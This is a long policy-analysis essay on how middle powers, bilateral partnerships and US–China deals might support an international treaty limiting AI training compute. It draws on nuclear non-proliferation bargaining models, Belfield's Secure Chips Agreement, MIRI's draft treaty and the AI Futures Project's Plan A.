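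The argument depends heavily on the assumption that access to AI will outweigh every other source of power. Amadori and colleagues say that outcomes are harder to predict if progress levels off before AI can automate its own development, and they model that case in less detail. Chatham House, the London think tank, regards the Emirates as a valued partner of the United States rather than a vassal. It considers alignment with a superpower the most rational option for some states, such as those facing acute threats or lacking technical capacity. A government that fears invasion next year may reasonably worry more about that threat than about who builds superintelligence.

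A low chance of success also doesn't make the wager a mistake unless the middle power has something better to do.

### A coalition of middle powers

Amadori, Alfour, Behrens and Miotti have proposed an alternative in which middle powers would form a coalition to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from developing superintelligence. The coalition would adopt a verification system such as the one in MIRI's draft treaty and use its combined economic weight to push others to adopt it.

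The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of world GDP and at least 20 per cent of world population. Until then, members could show one another that they were willing without provoking the superpowers or making large sacrifices while they had little leverage. The population condition is the harder one to meet. The European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have well over a fifth of the world's output but less than a tenth of its people. The European Union and India together would meet both conditions. Without India, the coalition would need several countries the size of Indonesia or Brazil.

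Once the agreement was in force, members would control exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside it and restrict imports of AI services from them. Any country that pursued dangerous AI research outside the verification system would face penalties that grew with the danger, from tighter export controls and targeted sanctions to broad embargoes and complete economic isolation. Members would agree in advance which steps were forbidden and how they would respond to each, so outsiders would know what to expect. Members would also respond together, so no single member would bear all the retaliation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

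The four researchers hope that membership would become steadily more attractive as the group grew, until each superpower could badly weaken the other by joining. But the plan has to work early. They accept that even complete economic isolation might not stop superpowers that believed superintelligence was close, since they might tolerate enormous temporary losses to reach it.

### Picking off members one at a time

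An early critic of the plan pointed out that the United States could pressure each member separately and make leaving attractive. For example, suppose five countries form a coalition that works as long as four remain, and a superpower offers one of them a small private benefit to leave. The country's choice matters only if exactly three of the others stay. If all four stay, the coalition survives without it, and if two or fewer stay, the coalition fails whatever it does, so in either case the country loses nothing by accepting. Every member can reason this way, so the superpower might break up the coalition by offering far less than the coalition was worth to its members.

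The plan's trade restrictions partly address this, since a country that left would lose access to the others' chips and equipment. The authors replied to the critic that they had not had time to deal with the problem in the first version, and that very heavy penalties for defection might help. But a failing coalition could not impose such penalties. The authors also said that the plan ultimately requires leaders who are deeply convinced of the danger. They argued that a government would be hard to tempt if it thought that even the best outcome of the race would effectively end its independence. At the United Nations in July, governments gave priority to building capacity, which suggests that few of them think so yet.

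The United States has at least considered asking its partners to choose between Pax Silica and competing initiatives. In August 2026, Taipei Times (2026) carried a Reuters report on a draft State Department letter to signatories of June's pro-growth AI statement. The draft warned that no country could combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of critical minerals, was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and China's organisation. The draft was undated, and the State Department would not comment on it.

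Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that the drafters never named China, so their wording could also cover an initiative among middle powers that didn't involve China. If one went ahead, Brookings thinks Washington could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the rules in cloud contracts, use its security relationships to discourage members or impose semiconductor tariffs. The opposing view relies on those same security relationships to make a country comfortable enough to accept limits. A coalition for a compute ceiling would presumably meet more resistance than the industrial cooperation Brookings describes.

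The Malaysia–United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, signed in October 2025, shows what exclusive terms can look like. Malaysia agreed to align with all American export controls and to ensure that its companies did not undermine them. It also had to consult Washington before making any digital trade agreement that jeopardised "essential U.S. interests". If it made a preferential economic agreement that jeopardised those interests, and consultations failed, the United States could end the deal and restore its tariff. Joining a compute limit would probably not have triggered the termination clause, but joining a coalition that gave its members trade preferences might have.

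In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs behind the agreement, and Malaysia's trade minister later said that it was no longer in force, according to the WTO Center's *Malaysia is the first country to cancel the US tariff agreement*. Separate deals can evidently bind a middle power quite tightly, but perhaps only while the superpower can still threaten it.

### An alternative to one patron

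Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks middle powers such as the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea should bargain harder within their partnerships. They should help the United States compete with China and insist on access to frontier AI in return. To make this demand credible, they need another possible supplier. China is the only one, so Forethought wants them to build a relationship with Beijing and be prepared to send it chips and chipmaking equipment if Washington refused them access.

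Exclusive partnerships would remove this alternative, and the partner would lose most of its influence as a result. A middle power that could credibly threaten to leave might ask for a compute limit as well as access. Forethought suggests that middle powers could demand a slowdown if the United States seemed on course for total dominance. It expects that Washington might refuse, since a leader that thinks the risk of losing control is low has much to lose from a pause.

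If a middle power carried out the threat, compute would move from one superpower to the other but the total would not fall, which is a drawback if the goal is a limit. The race might even speed up, because the United States would see its lead shrinking. Forethought itself lists more intense competition among the dangers of a world with several strong powers. The coalition that Amadori and colleagues describe would avoid this problem by cutting off both superpowers, but its members would have to give up both patrons at once.

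### Money riding on more compute

Partnerships can also give a country more to lose from a limit on compute. Jervis thought cooperation was especially hard when a military-industrial complex presses for arms for its own reasons, and data centres built under these partnerships could create a similar interest. Once a country has built the power plants and signed the leases, local officials, utilities and investors have reasons to oppose a limit that would leave the data centres half empty.

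Some of Forethought's advice would strengthen this interest. Forethought recommends that middle powers host secure data centres for frontier AI companies, and invest billions or even trillions of dollars in those companies, in return for guaranteed access. Either would give a company more to lose by cutting them off. But governments with large stakes in these companies would also lose money if a treaty stopped the companies from growing.

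The effect could easily outweigh the reassurance that a partnership provides. In the earlier invented example, a state with a weak AI programme needed compensation of 1 to accept a limit, and a guarantee and access to models reduced that to 0.5. If the limit would also cost the state 3 in lost income from data centres and shares, it needs 3.5, and the partnership has made a limit much harder to agree.

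The size of the loss would depend on what the data centres do. Those that mostly run existing models could keep earning money under a limit on training, and even MIRI's draft would let large clusters operate under inspection. Sites meant for frontier training would lose far more, as would shares whose price assumes rapid growth. The CNAS proposal to keep such training in the United States and its closest allies would therefore leave most partners with less to lose from a limit, and the terms of the Gulf deals matter for the same reason. Public opinion could also make limits easier to reach. Jervis expected arms races to weaken when pressing domestic needs competed with them, and data centres compete with households for electricity.

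### Middle powers as go-betweens

A country that has joined one side may also find it harder to persuade the other. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, studies "technological swing states" that could act as brokers between the US and China. Caballero-Anthony (2026), in *A World Rearmed*, thinks that arms control in general now falls to middle powers and regional coalitions, since no great power wants new constraints. She expects it to proceed more through quiet diplomacy and norm-building than through grand treaties.

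Covi Franklin (2026) applies this idea to AI and Europe, arguing that China had good reason to distrust Western middle powers while they sided with the United States on almost every economic and military question. Franklin's example is AUKUS, the 2021 defence pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which in Franklin's view made Britain part of a military effort to check China in the Pacific. China could then hardly treat British proposals on AI as neutral. But transatlantic relations have since worsened, most visibly over Trump's attempts to take over Greenland, and Franklin thinks the rift gives European governments room for a real dialogue with Beijing. The Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, has welcomed recent visits by European leaders as a pragmatic turn.

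Franklin would use this leeway for fairly modest purposes. Middle powers would set mandatory safety rules for every model in their markets, whoever made it, and would develop joint procedures for AI incidents with both superpowers. Franklin does not propose a compute limit, expecting governments to resist measures that directly slow frontier development. Franklin admits that influence over China may achieve little if the United States presses on regardless, but hopes that Chinese agreement would strengthen Americans who want more safety, and that a president after Trump might join rules the other major powers had already accepted.

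The evidence for this argument is limited. China signed the declaration at Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, two years after AUKUS, so the pact had not ruled out British diplomacy on AI. Washington and Beijing reached their September accord without an evident go-between. A neutral country might be more useful in harder negotiations, such as those over who should inspect American and Chinese data centres. Britain would probably not be the first choice as a go-between even now, because it remains in AUKUS.

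### What states might do if alliances weakened

Even if partnerships stand in the way of a limit, weakening them may not help. Very few states can defend themselves alone against several neighbours, so Jervis thought that expecting help from allies was almost necessary for states to be secure without threatening one another. A country that loses its ally has to find protection elsewhere. It might choose a treaty, but it might also choose its own AI programme, or even nuclear weapons, which could well be cheaper than catching up in AI.

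Several American allies are already building their own AI capacity. Brookings describes Noetra, a Japanese project to develop AI for robots and industry, which has investment from 44 companies and organisations and plans a cluster of about 27,500 advanced Nvidia chips. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, the cluster could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about a day. MIRI's draft would ban training altogether at that level. South Korea produced eight notable models in 2025, against 59 from the United States and 35 from China. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", backed by up to 10 billion euros of public money.

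Japan and South Korea have these programmes even though both have American guarantees and belong to Pax Silica. Doubts about American reliability probably help to explain the programmes, especially since Washington interrupted access to Anthropic's models in June. If the alliances weakened further, the programmes would presumably grow. None of them is close to the frontier, and five American companies alone expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. Negotiators could ignore such programmes for now if they set a ceiling above the largest existing training runs. If the ceiling were as low as MIRI's, they would also have to win over every government that had built one of these programmes.

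Middle powers with more independence would not necessarily use it to seek a limit. Brookings proposes that they pool money for computing, including major training runs, at a cost of several hundred billion dollars. According to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, expects much of the world to turn somewhat more towards Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Either course would make these countries less dependent on Washington while increasing demand for compute.

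## The case for building bilateral deals into the treaty

One view is that a working treaty usually needs both multilateral and bilateral agreements. Supporters and critics of early partnerships, by contrast, both tend to treat a bilateral deal as something outside a multilateral limit, which either prepares the way for it or gets in its way. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, the political scientist Verdier (2008) argued that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 needed both kinds of agreement. Under that treaty, most states gave up the right to build nuclear weapons and five kept theirs. The superpowers wrote one text for everybody, then used private rewards and threats to bring in particular states that would not have signed for the text alone.

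A compute treaty on this pattern would have one set of rules, and its sponsors would add protection, chips or access to models for the few states that needed more. A state would get these extras only if it joined and complied, so the sponsors would not have to attach conditions to protection they had already given.

### What one signature costs

Verdier begins with two rival neighbours, such as Brazil and Argentina. Building nuclear weapons costs each of them c. The strength of their rivalry is z, the amount a state gains if only it has weapons and loses if only its rival does. The table shows the result for one of them.

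| | Its rival disarms | Its rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| It disarms | 0 | −z |
| It arms | z − c | −c |

If z is larger than c, arming leaves the state better off by z − c, whatever its rival does. The same is true for the rival, so they face a prisoner's dilemma in which both arm and end up with −c, although both would have preferred to disarm together.

An outside power that wants neither of them to arm can offer a reward, a, for joining a treaty and threaten a penalty, d, for staying out. Each state joins if the two together at least match what it would gain by arming:

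a + d ≥ z − c

If z is 10 and c is 4, for example, the outside power has to make joining better than staying out by 6. It could do this with a reward of 4 and a penalty of 2.

The outside power must also deter members from cheating, and the penalty this requires depends on how often inspectors catch cheats. In the same example, the penalty for a state that is caught must be at least 8 if inspectors miss half of all cheats, but 4 is enough if they miss a quarter. A heavier penalty for staying out lets the sponsors offer members a smaller reward. Members then have less to lose by cheating, so the penalty for cheating must be heavier too.

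Verdier then considers many such pairs, with rivalries of different strengths, and finds that the sponsors do best to treat states in three ways. States with little to gain from arming, such as Mexico and Peru, join on the treaty's own terms. States in the middle need something extra. South Korea, for instance, gave up a plan to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for a bomb after Washington threatened to stop supplying a reactor and promised to keep US forces there. The third group, which includes India and Pakistan, would take too much to win over, so the sponsors leave them out and punish them by restricting nuclear trade. Verdier's statistical test on treaty membership broadly supports this pattern.

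The same arithmetic suggests that the sponsors would have to pay many more states under a low compute ceiling than under a high one. Few governments could afford to train a model larger than any that exists today. For most of them c is larger than z, and a ceiling at that level would not deprive them of anything they could have had. But any government with a few thousand good chips could do a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft would ban training.

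### One treaty or many deals

The sponsors could offer every state the terms that the middle group needs, but most states would then receive more than they needed to join. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, call this excess the "member surplus". It arises because a uniform treaty has to offer every member enough to attract the most reluctant one. Separate deals avoid the surplus by giving each state only what it needs, but each deal takes work to negotiate, monitor and maintain. The best design depends on whether the surplus is larger than the cost of that work.

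Suppose five states need 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 to join, and each agreement, bilateral or multilateral, costs 2.5 to negotiate. These numbers are invented.

| Design | Paid to states | Cost of negotiating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One treaty that pays each state 8 | 40 | 2.5 | 42.5 |
| Five bilateral deals | 15 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| A treaty that pays each state 2, with top-ups of 1 and 6 | 17 | 7.5 | 24.5 |
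| The same treaty without the last state | 9 | 5 | 14 |

The uniform treaty is by far the most expensive because it pays states 25 more than they need. A modest treaty with two top-ups is the cheapest way to include every state. Leaving out the last state saves another 10.5, so the sponsors should include it only if its membership is worth more than that to them.

If the last state is a minor power with a dangerous neighbour, 10.5 may be too much. But the states with the most compute have the most to give up, so in AI the most important states are likely to require the most in return for joining. A limit that left out the state requiring the most could well leave out the United States or China, and then it would limit very little. Verdier could treat exclusion as tolerable partly because nuclear rivalries are often local, but a model trained in an excluded country could affect every member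 of a compute treaty.

Tailored deals also require the sponsors to know what each state needs. Suppose they know that the five figures are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 but not which state has which. Every state then has a reason to say that it needs 8, and five separate deals would cost 52.5, even more than the uniform treaty. Thompson and Verdier conclude that the sponsors should make every state the same offer in this situation. An offer of 3 would attract four of the states for a total of 14.5. Including the fifth would mean paying every state 8, which would cost 28 more.

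Outsiders can see some of what a government would lose under a compute limit, such as its chips and power stations. It is harder to judge how much the government fears its neighbours, and an ally can exaggerate its fear to get better terms. The United States probably knows enough about Japan or South Korea to resist the worst exaggerations, but it knows much less about what China would need.

Thompson and Verdier expect states to combine a treaty with terms tailored to individual states when agreements are expensive to negotiate and police, when the costs of complying differ widely between states, and when one state's actions greatly affect others. All three conditions seem to hold for compute. They also hold for climate change, where negotiators did much of the tailoring inside a single treaty. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set different emissions targets for industrial countries and none for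 developing countries. Japan, Canada and Russia held out until the European Union let them count more of the carbon absorbed by forests and other natural stores toward their targets, then ratified.

A compute treaty could make similar concessions, such as a larger allowance of unmonitored chips or a later starting date for a reluctant state. But these would loosen the limit itself, while a security guarantee or a payment would not. Kyoto is also a discouraging precedent for participation. Thompson and Verdier expect exclusion to be most common under these conditions, and only 38 countries accepted binding targets. The two largest emitters, China and the United States, were not among them.

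Putting the extra terms in a separate deal lets the sponsors reward one state in relative privacy, without having to justify it to all the others. Poorer states may prefer a single treaty with different terms for different members, because they can then bargain as a group.

### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) applies the nuclear pattern to chips. Members of its proposed Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state without certified regulation of frontier AI. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set the standards and check that states met them. A state that fell short could regain access by complying.

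For a state that can already buy these chips, the agreement works mainly as Verdier's penalty d, since staying out would end its supply. For China, which cannot buy the best American chips, access would be a reward. Either way, chips would reduce what the sponsors had to pay in other forms. If access is worth 2 to each of the five states in the example, the first three would join just to keep their supply. The other two would need payments of only 1 and 6, and the lowest cost of including all five would fall from 24.5 to 14.5. These figures leave out the sales that suppliers would lose by cutting off states that stayed out.

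Chips suit this purpose better than most goods. Belfield notes that each generation becomes outdated too quickly for a state to stay at the frontier by stockpiling, so it would have to keep complying to keep buying. The agreement would also need active support from only five suppliers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

Belfield would build the system in four steps. First, manufacturers would give each chip an identity number, and a register of chips and their owners could begin with reports from only six companies. Second, auditors would check at random that the chips were where the register placed them, and each owner would remain responsible for a chip until someone else took it over. Third, manufacturers would add security features to the chips. One feature would let an inspector send a chip a coded signal and time its reply, which would take slightly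 longer if a smuggler had moved the chip to a more distant country. Members would withhold chips from states that stayed outside the agency only in the fourth step.

This rule concerns regulation and does not cap compute. Belfield wants the agency to promote frontier AI as well as make it safe, and a certified state could keep training larger models. But members could use the agreement to enforce a compute limit by making compliance a condition of certification. The register would help because inspectors would already know who owned the chips.

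Belfield also proposes an AI project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would develop frontier models together, somewhat as several countries paid for the F-35 fighter aircraft. Participants might have to join the Secure Chips Agreement. Together, the two proposals closely resemble Verdier's three groups. Any certified state could buy chips, close allies would also get a share in the project, and adversaries that didn't meet the conditions for chips would get neither.

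However, the project would be an odd reward for accepting a compute limit. Belfield thinks its data centre could eventually support a training run of 10^29 FLOP, 100,000 times the size at which MIRI's draft would ban training. But if manufacturers sold their newest chips first or only to the project, most of the largest training runs would take place in one organisation. Its members might later find it easier to cap those runs than runs by several competing companies.

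China would probably be the main outsider. Belfield expects the international agency to consist of American allies without China, and would keep adversaries out of the joint project for fear of espionage. He thinks the project could still reassure those adversaries. Its managers would have to tell the member governments when a training run was due, how long it would last and how much compute it would use, and they could pass some of this on to Beijing. A plan for a surprise attack would also be hard to keep secret among so many allies.

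This might calm China somewhat, but it gives China little reason to limit its own compute. Belfield's agreement offers China a way to buy chips again, which existing export controls do not, but he admits China could still see it as hostile. China has complained about earlier non-proliferation rules, so it might well prefer to make its own chips rather than let an agency run by American allies certify its regulation.

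The United States might also want large concessions before it joins. Verdier's sponsors want restraint from other states and can reward it while keeping their own weapons. But a compute limit of the kind MIRI proposes would bind its sponsors too, and the country with the largest lead would give up the most. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models the decision as a choice between joining a treaty and racing. Even a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race may do better by joining, if it thinks racing is dangerous enough and doesn't value victory too highly. If the leader still refuses, the state behind can offer it concessions. China might therefore have to offer concessions to the United States, while most proposals for chip access assume the reverse.

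### Sponsors who disagree

Verdier treats the nuclear powers as a single player, and Thompson and Verdier make the same assumption whenever a treaty has several founders. This was reasonable for the early nuclear regime. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, but both wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb, and until 1977 they had an effective monopoly on nuclear fuel.

The assumption then failed. India's nuclear test in 1974 had led the main suppliers to form a group to control exports. The United States, Canada and Australia wanted tight rules, but France, West Germany, Switzerland and Belgium were willing to build plants that could enrich uranium or extract plutonium. The group did not meet for thirteen years. Verdier found that fewer countries joined the treaty while the suppliers were divided, and that more joined after the suppliers tightened their rules together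 in the early 1990s. The end of the Cold War may explain part of the recovery, but the record suggests that a customer with a choice of suppliers is harder to win over.

Either of two groups could sponsor a compute treaty, and each has a weakness. The United States and its chipmaking allies already cooperate on export controls and could probably agree on what to offer other states, but this group would exclude China. MIRI's draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would instead make the United States and China the first members of an Executive Council governing the agreement, and states with particular leverage over AI might join the council later.

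These two sponsors would cover nearly all the compute but would find it much harder to coordinate. A country that lost access to American chips might turn to Chinese ones. Washington and Beijing might also compete for the same country's signature, and each would then offer more than was necessary. To prevent this, they would have to agree on the extra terms each could offer its partners, as well as on the ceiling. China would find it hard to accept an American promise to defend Japan as one of those terms, and harder to accept a promise of 100,000 advanced chips for a new data centre, since the chips would add to the compute that the treaty was supposed to control.

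### Extras that may not last

Both models also assume that states believe the sponsors' promises and threats. Verdier does so to keep his model simple, but his own history shows how much depends on this assumption, because a security guarantee has value only while it continues. Soviet assurances became less credible in the late 1980s, and Russia withdrew them in 1991. Verdier thinks this led North Korea, Iraq and Iran to speed up their nuclear programmes. All three belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its rules did not restrain them once the Soviet assurances were gone.

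A treaty that relied on many such promises could be fragile. If a patron let one lapse, the state that depended on it might leave the treaty, and its rivals would then have a reason to leave as well.

A compute limit could also weaken the bilateral deals that support it. India would join the nuclear treaty only if the nuclear powers disarmed. Verdier argues that they could not agree to this, because serious disarmament would have made their security guarantees less credible to the middle group. A compute limit could create a similar conflict for an ally that relied on America's lead in AI for protection. It would be safer to offer such a state benefits that a ceiling on training would not affect, such as a nuclear guarantee, money or access to existing models.

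### When one deal changes the price of the next

Verdier also assumes that each state has a single rival, so a deal with one pair of neighbours does not affect anyone else. He accepts that this is not quite true, because Chile also worries about Brazil and Argentina. The assumption is much less plausible for AI. Because of the security dilemma, chips that reassure Japan may alarm China, which would then need a larger inducement to sign. The five-state example also left out this effect. If the top-up for one state increased the inducement another needed by more than the combined design saved, that design would no longer require the smallest total inducement.

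Economists have studied such side effects in trade. Aghion, Antràs and Helpman (2007), in *Negotiating free trade*, consider a leading country that wants two others to join a free trade area. The leader can make both an offer at the same time, which fails if either refuses, so it has to give each as much as that country would have with no agreement. Or it can sign an agreement with the first country and then approach the second, which compares the offer with being the only country outside.

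Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the two followers has 5 without an agreement, and that an agreement among all three countries would be worth 20 in total. The leader keeps whatever it does not have to give the others.

| Effect of the first deal on the second follower | What the second follower would have outside | Leader keeps after separate deals | Leader keeps after a joint offer |
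|---|---|---|---|
| Harms it | 3 | 12 | 10 |
| No effect | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Helps it | 7 | 8 | 10 |

Separate deals require the leader to offer less when the first deal harms the country left out, and more when it helps that country. If the effects differ between the countries, the leader should sign first with the one that would gain more from staying outside, before there is an agreement for that country to benefit from.

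Bilateral deals about compute can encourage other countries to join or to stay out. If the United States and one partner agreed to share chips with each other and deny them to everyone else, a third country would be worse off outside the deal and easier to recruit. If they agreed only to limit their own training, the third country would benefit from their restraint without giving anything up, and each new signatory would make staying out more attractive.

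Environmental treaties have a similar problem. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) describes the standard result that, without extra incentives, typically only two or three countries join. Most models of this kind treat countries as interchangeable, so only the number that join matters. But compute is so concentrated that two or three countries could be enough if they were the right ones. To bring in many more, the sponsors would need to penalize countries that stay out, as Belfield's agreement does by withholding chips.

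In every row of the table, all three countries eventually join, because no smaller agreement produces as much in total. Aghion and colleagues show that this can change when governments give special weight to the profits of particular industries. Suppose an agreement between the leader and the first follower is worth 16 to the two of them, and the second follower would have 7 outside it. The leader gives the first follower 5 and keeps 11. That is more than the 10 it would keep after a joint offer, or the 8 it would keep if it went on to add the second follower. So it stops at two, although joint talks would have brought in all three. Aghion and colleagues call such a partial agreement a "stumbling bloc".

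If the American government valued its AI companies' sales highly, it might prefer a chip deal with one rich partner to a general limit. The partnership would then replace the treaty.

Separate deals can also succeed where joint talks would fail. Suppose the leader and the two followers each have 5 without an agreement, and a full agreement is worth 14 to them in total, slightly less than the 15 they have now. The leader would not make a joint offer, because it would keep only 4 after giving each follower 5. But if a first deal worth 10 to its two parties would leave the second follower with only 2, the leader could sign the first follower for 5 and the second for 2, and keep 7. In the trade debate's terms, the first deal is a "building bloc".

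This result gives little reason to expect that partnerships with other countries would bring in China. The second follower starts with 5 and ends up with 2, and it signs only because being excluded would be no better. A country that could make its own chips or form its own group would have a better alternative. Even if China signed under such pressure, it would have a reason to leave as soon as its position improved. The approach seems more promising with smaller states that depend on imported chips.

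### Making the deals depend on one another

The order of the deals also matters, because what the first country gains by signing may depend on whether the second joins later, and the leader may lose interest in the second once it has the first. Aghion and colleagues show that the first country may then refuse an offer it would otherwise have accepted. The leader can solve this by committing to bring in the second country, or by promising the first a different payment if the second stays out.

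For compute, this could mean that South Korea accepts a ceiling on the understanding that Japan will too, and gets extra protection or freer access to models if Japan refuses. Thompson and Verdier leave conditions of this kind out of their model. They point out that most multilateral treaties take effect only after a minimum number of states have signed, but think such a clause would not work for a regime that relies on bilateral treaties. It might work if the sponsors wrote the bilateral deals into the main treaty, or had them take effect on the same day. Settling partnerships first would make this harder, since states that sign separate deals years apart cannot easily make each one depend on all the others.

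Too much dependence is also risky, because a single refusal could then bring down the whole arrangement. *Trade Negotiations under Alternative Bargaining Structure* (Sen and Biswas, 2015) changes the trade model so that the leader can go ahead with whichever countries accept its joint offer. The stumbling-bloc outcome never occurs in this version of the model.

A compute treaty could survive without a country that has a few thousand chips, but not without China or the United States. Its sponsors could therefore include a clause bringing the treaty and the bilateral deals attached to it into force once both of those countries had ratified, regardless of how many smaller states had not.

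## The case for a US–China agreement first, widened later

If a compute treaty takes effect only once both the United States and China ratify it, either government can block it. Some writers therefore propose that the two negotiate the limit between themselves first and bring in other countries later. They consider a US–China agreement the most important bilateral arrangement, well ahead of American partnerships with allies.

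MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next-closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two countries could therefore begin a pause by themselves, but they would soon need other countries to join.

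### MIRI's council of two

MIRI's draft would let its technical body make urgent changes, subject to an Executive Council whose only members at first would be the United States and China. If waiting would endanger security, the body could immediately change the training thresholds, the number of chips an owner may hold unmonitored, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would last 30 days unless the Council objected.

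Each country would keep control of its own monitored facilities. The draft also protects the American and Chinese governments' ability to check each other's compliance themselves, so neither would have to rely on the technical body alone.

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once. In reply to the objection that countries outside the agreement would carry on, it recommends starting with transparency and confidence-building, then developing verification methods and adding commitments gradually. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 could be an early step of this kind, although it does not commit either government to further steps.

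Other countries would have reasons to join. The founders would pay for most of the monitoring in the early years, when it costs most, and richer members would help poorer ones with later costs. Members could also use the coalition's computing clusters for permitted applications. Countries that stayed out would get no advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, and members would refuse to import their AI services. If they still refused to join, the coalition could impose sanctions and visa bans. If any country, member or not, came close to building superintelligence, the coalition could escalate to cyber operations and finally to seizing or disabling the hardware.

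A country outside the agreement could cause trouble without getting that far. Researchers might move there, a member might secretly send banned work there, and companies in other countries might lobby against joining for fear of cheaper competition from it. MIRI therefore proposes making it illegal for members' citizens and companies to fund, teach or carry out banned research anywhere.

Most countries could not resist this pressure for long, because they cannot make advanced chips and the ones they own wear out. But the pressure would work only if Taiwan and the Netherlands, home to TSMC and ASML, took part. MIRI counts both countries among the key players. Its agreement would therefore need at least four governments to work, although the US and China would be in charge.

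### The AI Futures Project's Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a more permissive proposal, a scenario called Plan A. The group's *AI 2040* describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

| Date in the scenario | What happens |
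|---|---|
| 2028 | AI dominates the American presidential election |
| 2029 | The United States and China make the deal, declare their compute and pause new training runs |
| Early 2030s | Training resumes under inspection, and both countries raise the ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate |
| Mid-2030s | Developers pause again, at AI that matches the best human experts |
| About 2040 | Superintelligence arrives, if research on safety has succeeded |

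Plan A would restrict compute much less than MIRI's draft. The world's stock of chips would keep growing, though governments would slow the growth with tradable permits for compute. The plan would mainly restrict how developers used the chips, by requiring them to publish their algorithms and training methods so that other countries could see dangerous work and object to it. Developers would not publish model weights, the internal numbers needed to run a model independently.

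In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026), a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's writing, says the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They would then trace existing chips through customer records and the power that large data centres use, and move them to sites that both sides could audit. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that this would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The monitoring equipment does not exist yet but could be ready in a year or two. It would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

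Letting compute grow during the deal makes a collapse more dangerous. In Kokotajlo's example, a country is a year away from superintelligence when the deal begins in 2029, and by 2033 it might have enough additional chips to get there in a month. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that this matters little to someone who thinks an ordinary race would almost certainly end in extinction, but a great deal to someone who puts that risk at 10 per cent and expects a shortage of compute to keep progress gradual.

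Plan A's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction", meaning each country could destroy the other's new data centres if the deal failed. The new chips could be built to stop working unless they kept receiving coded messages from the rival. Each country could also put its new data centres in a third country that the rival's forces could easily reach. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the scenario, in which Canada hosts China's data centres and Mongolia hosts America's. If the deal failed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its own chips to keep them out of American hands. The same would happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed. Kokotajlo hopes that this would be expensive but kill few people, whereas missile strikes on data centres near Washington could start a world war.

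A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that a government could use this power for reasons unrelated to AI safety. For instance, China might gain by destroying both countries' AI chips if its economy depended less on them than America's did. The essay adds that radar can detect a nuclear missile launch, but experts might disagree about whether a rival had started a dangerous training run.

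Kokotajlo says the deal could not stay bilateral, because other countries also have AI programmes and parts of the chip supply chain. The two governments would consult some of them from the start and bring most major countries into a group called the Consortium within a year or two. Each member would regulate its own companies. Alexander is more dismissive of the other countries, calling them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, but Alexander does not think the plan strictly needs them.

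The scenario's own text is closer to Alexander's description. Members would ban a training method everywhere once a majority considered it unsafe, with each country's vote "weighted by bargaining clout". In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after their release, which Chinese regulators consider safe but American regulators do not. The American president and Xi argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that covers both countries, and no other government takes part in the decision.

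Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt it or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo thinks that even if they did, there would be roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. He recommends the plan because he considers every alternative worse.

### Why start with two

Two governments can reach agreement more easily than a larger group can. If each government independently has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a proposed rule, the chance that all of them accept it is 81 per cent with two governments and 35 per cent with ten.

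This also matters after the limit takes effect, because negotiators would have to keep lowering the ceiling as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would, after three years, permit models as capable as those that needed 8 × 10^24 FLOP when negotiators set it. For comparison, MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model close to the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A three-year dispute over revising the ceiling could therefore undo much of the limit's effect. For this reason, MIRI wants few governments to have a say in revisions.

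The United States and China also hold most of the compute that a limit would cover. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned that many traditional American allies could be left behind. Giving those allies a veto from the start would bring little additional compute under the agreement and create many ways for it to fail.

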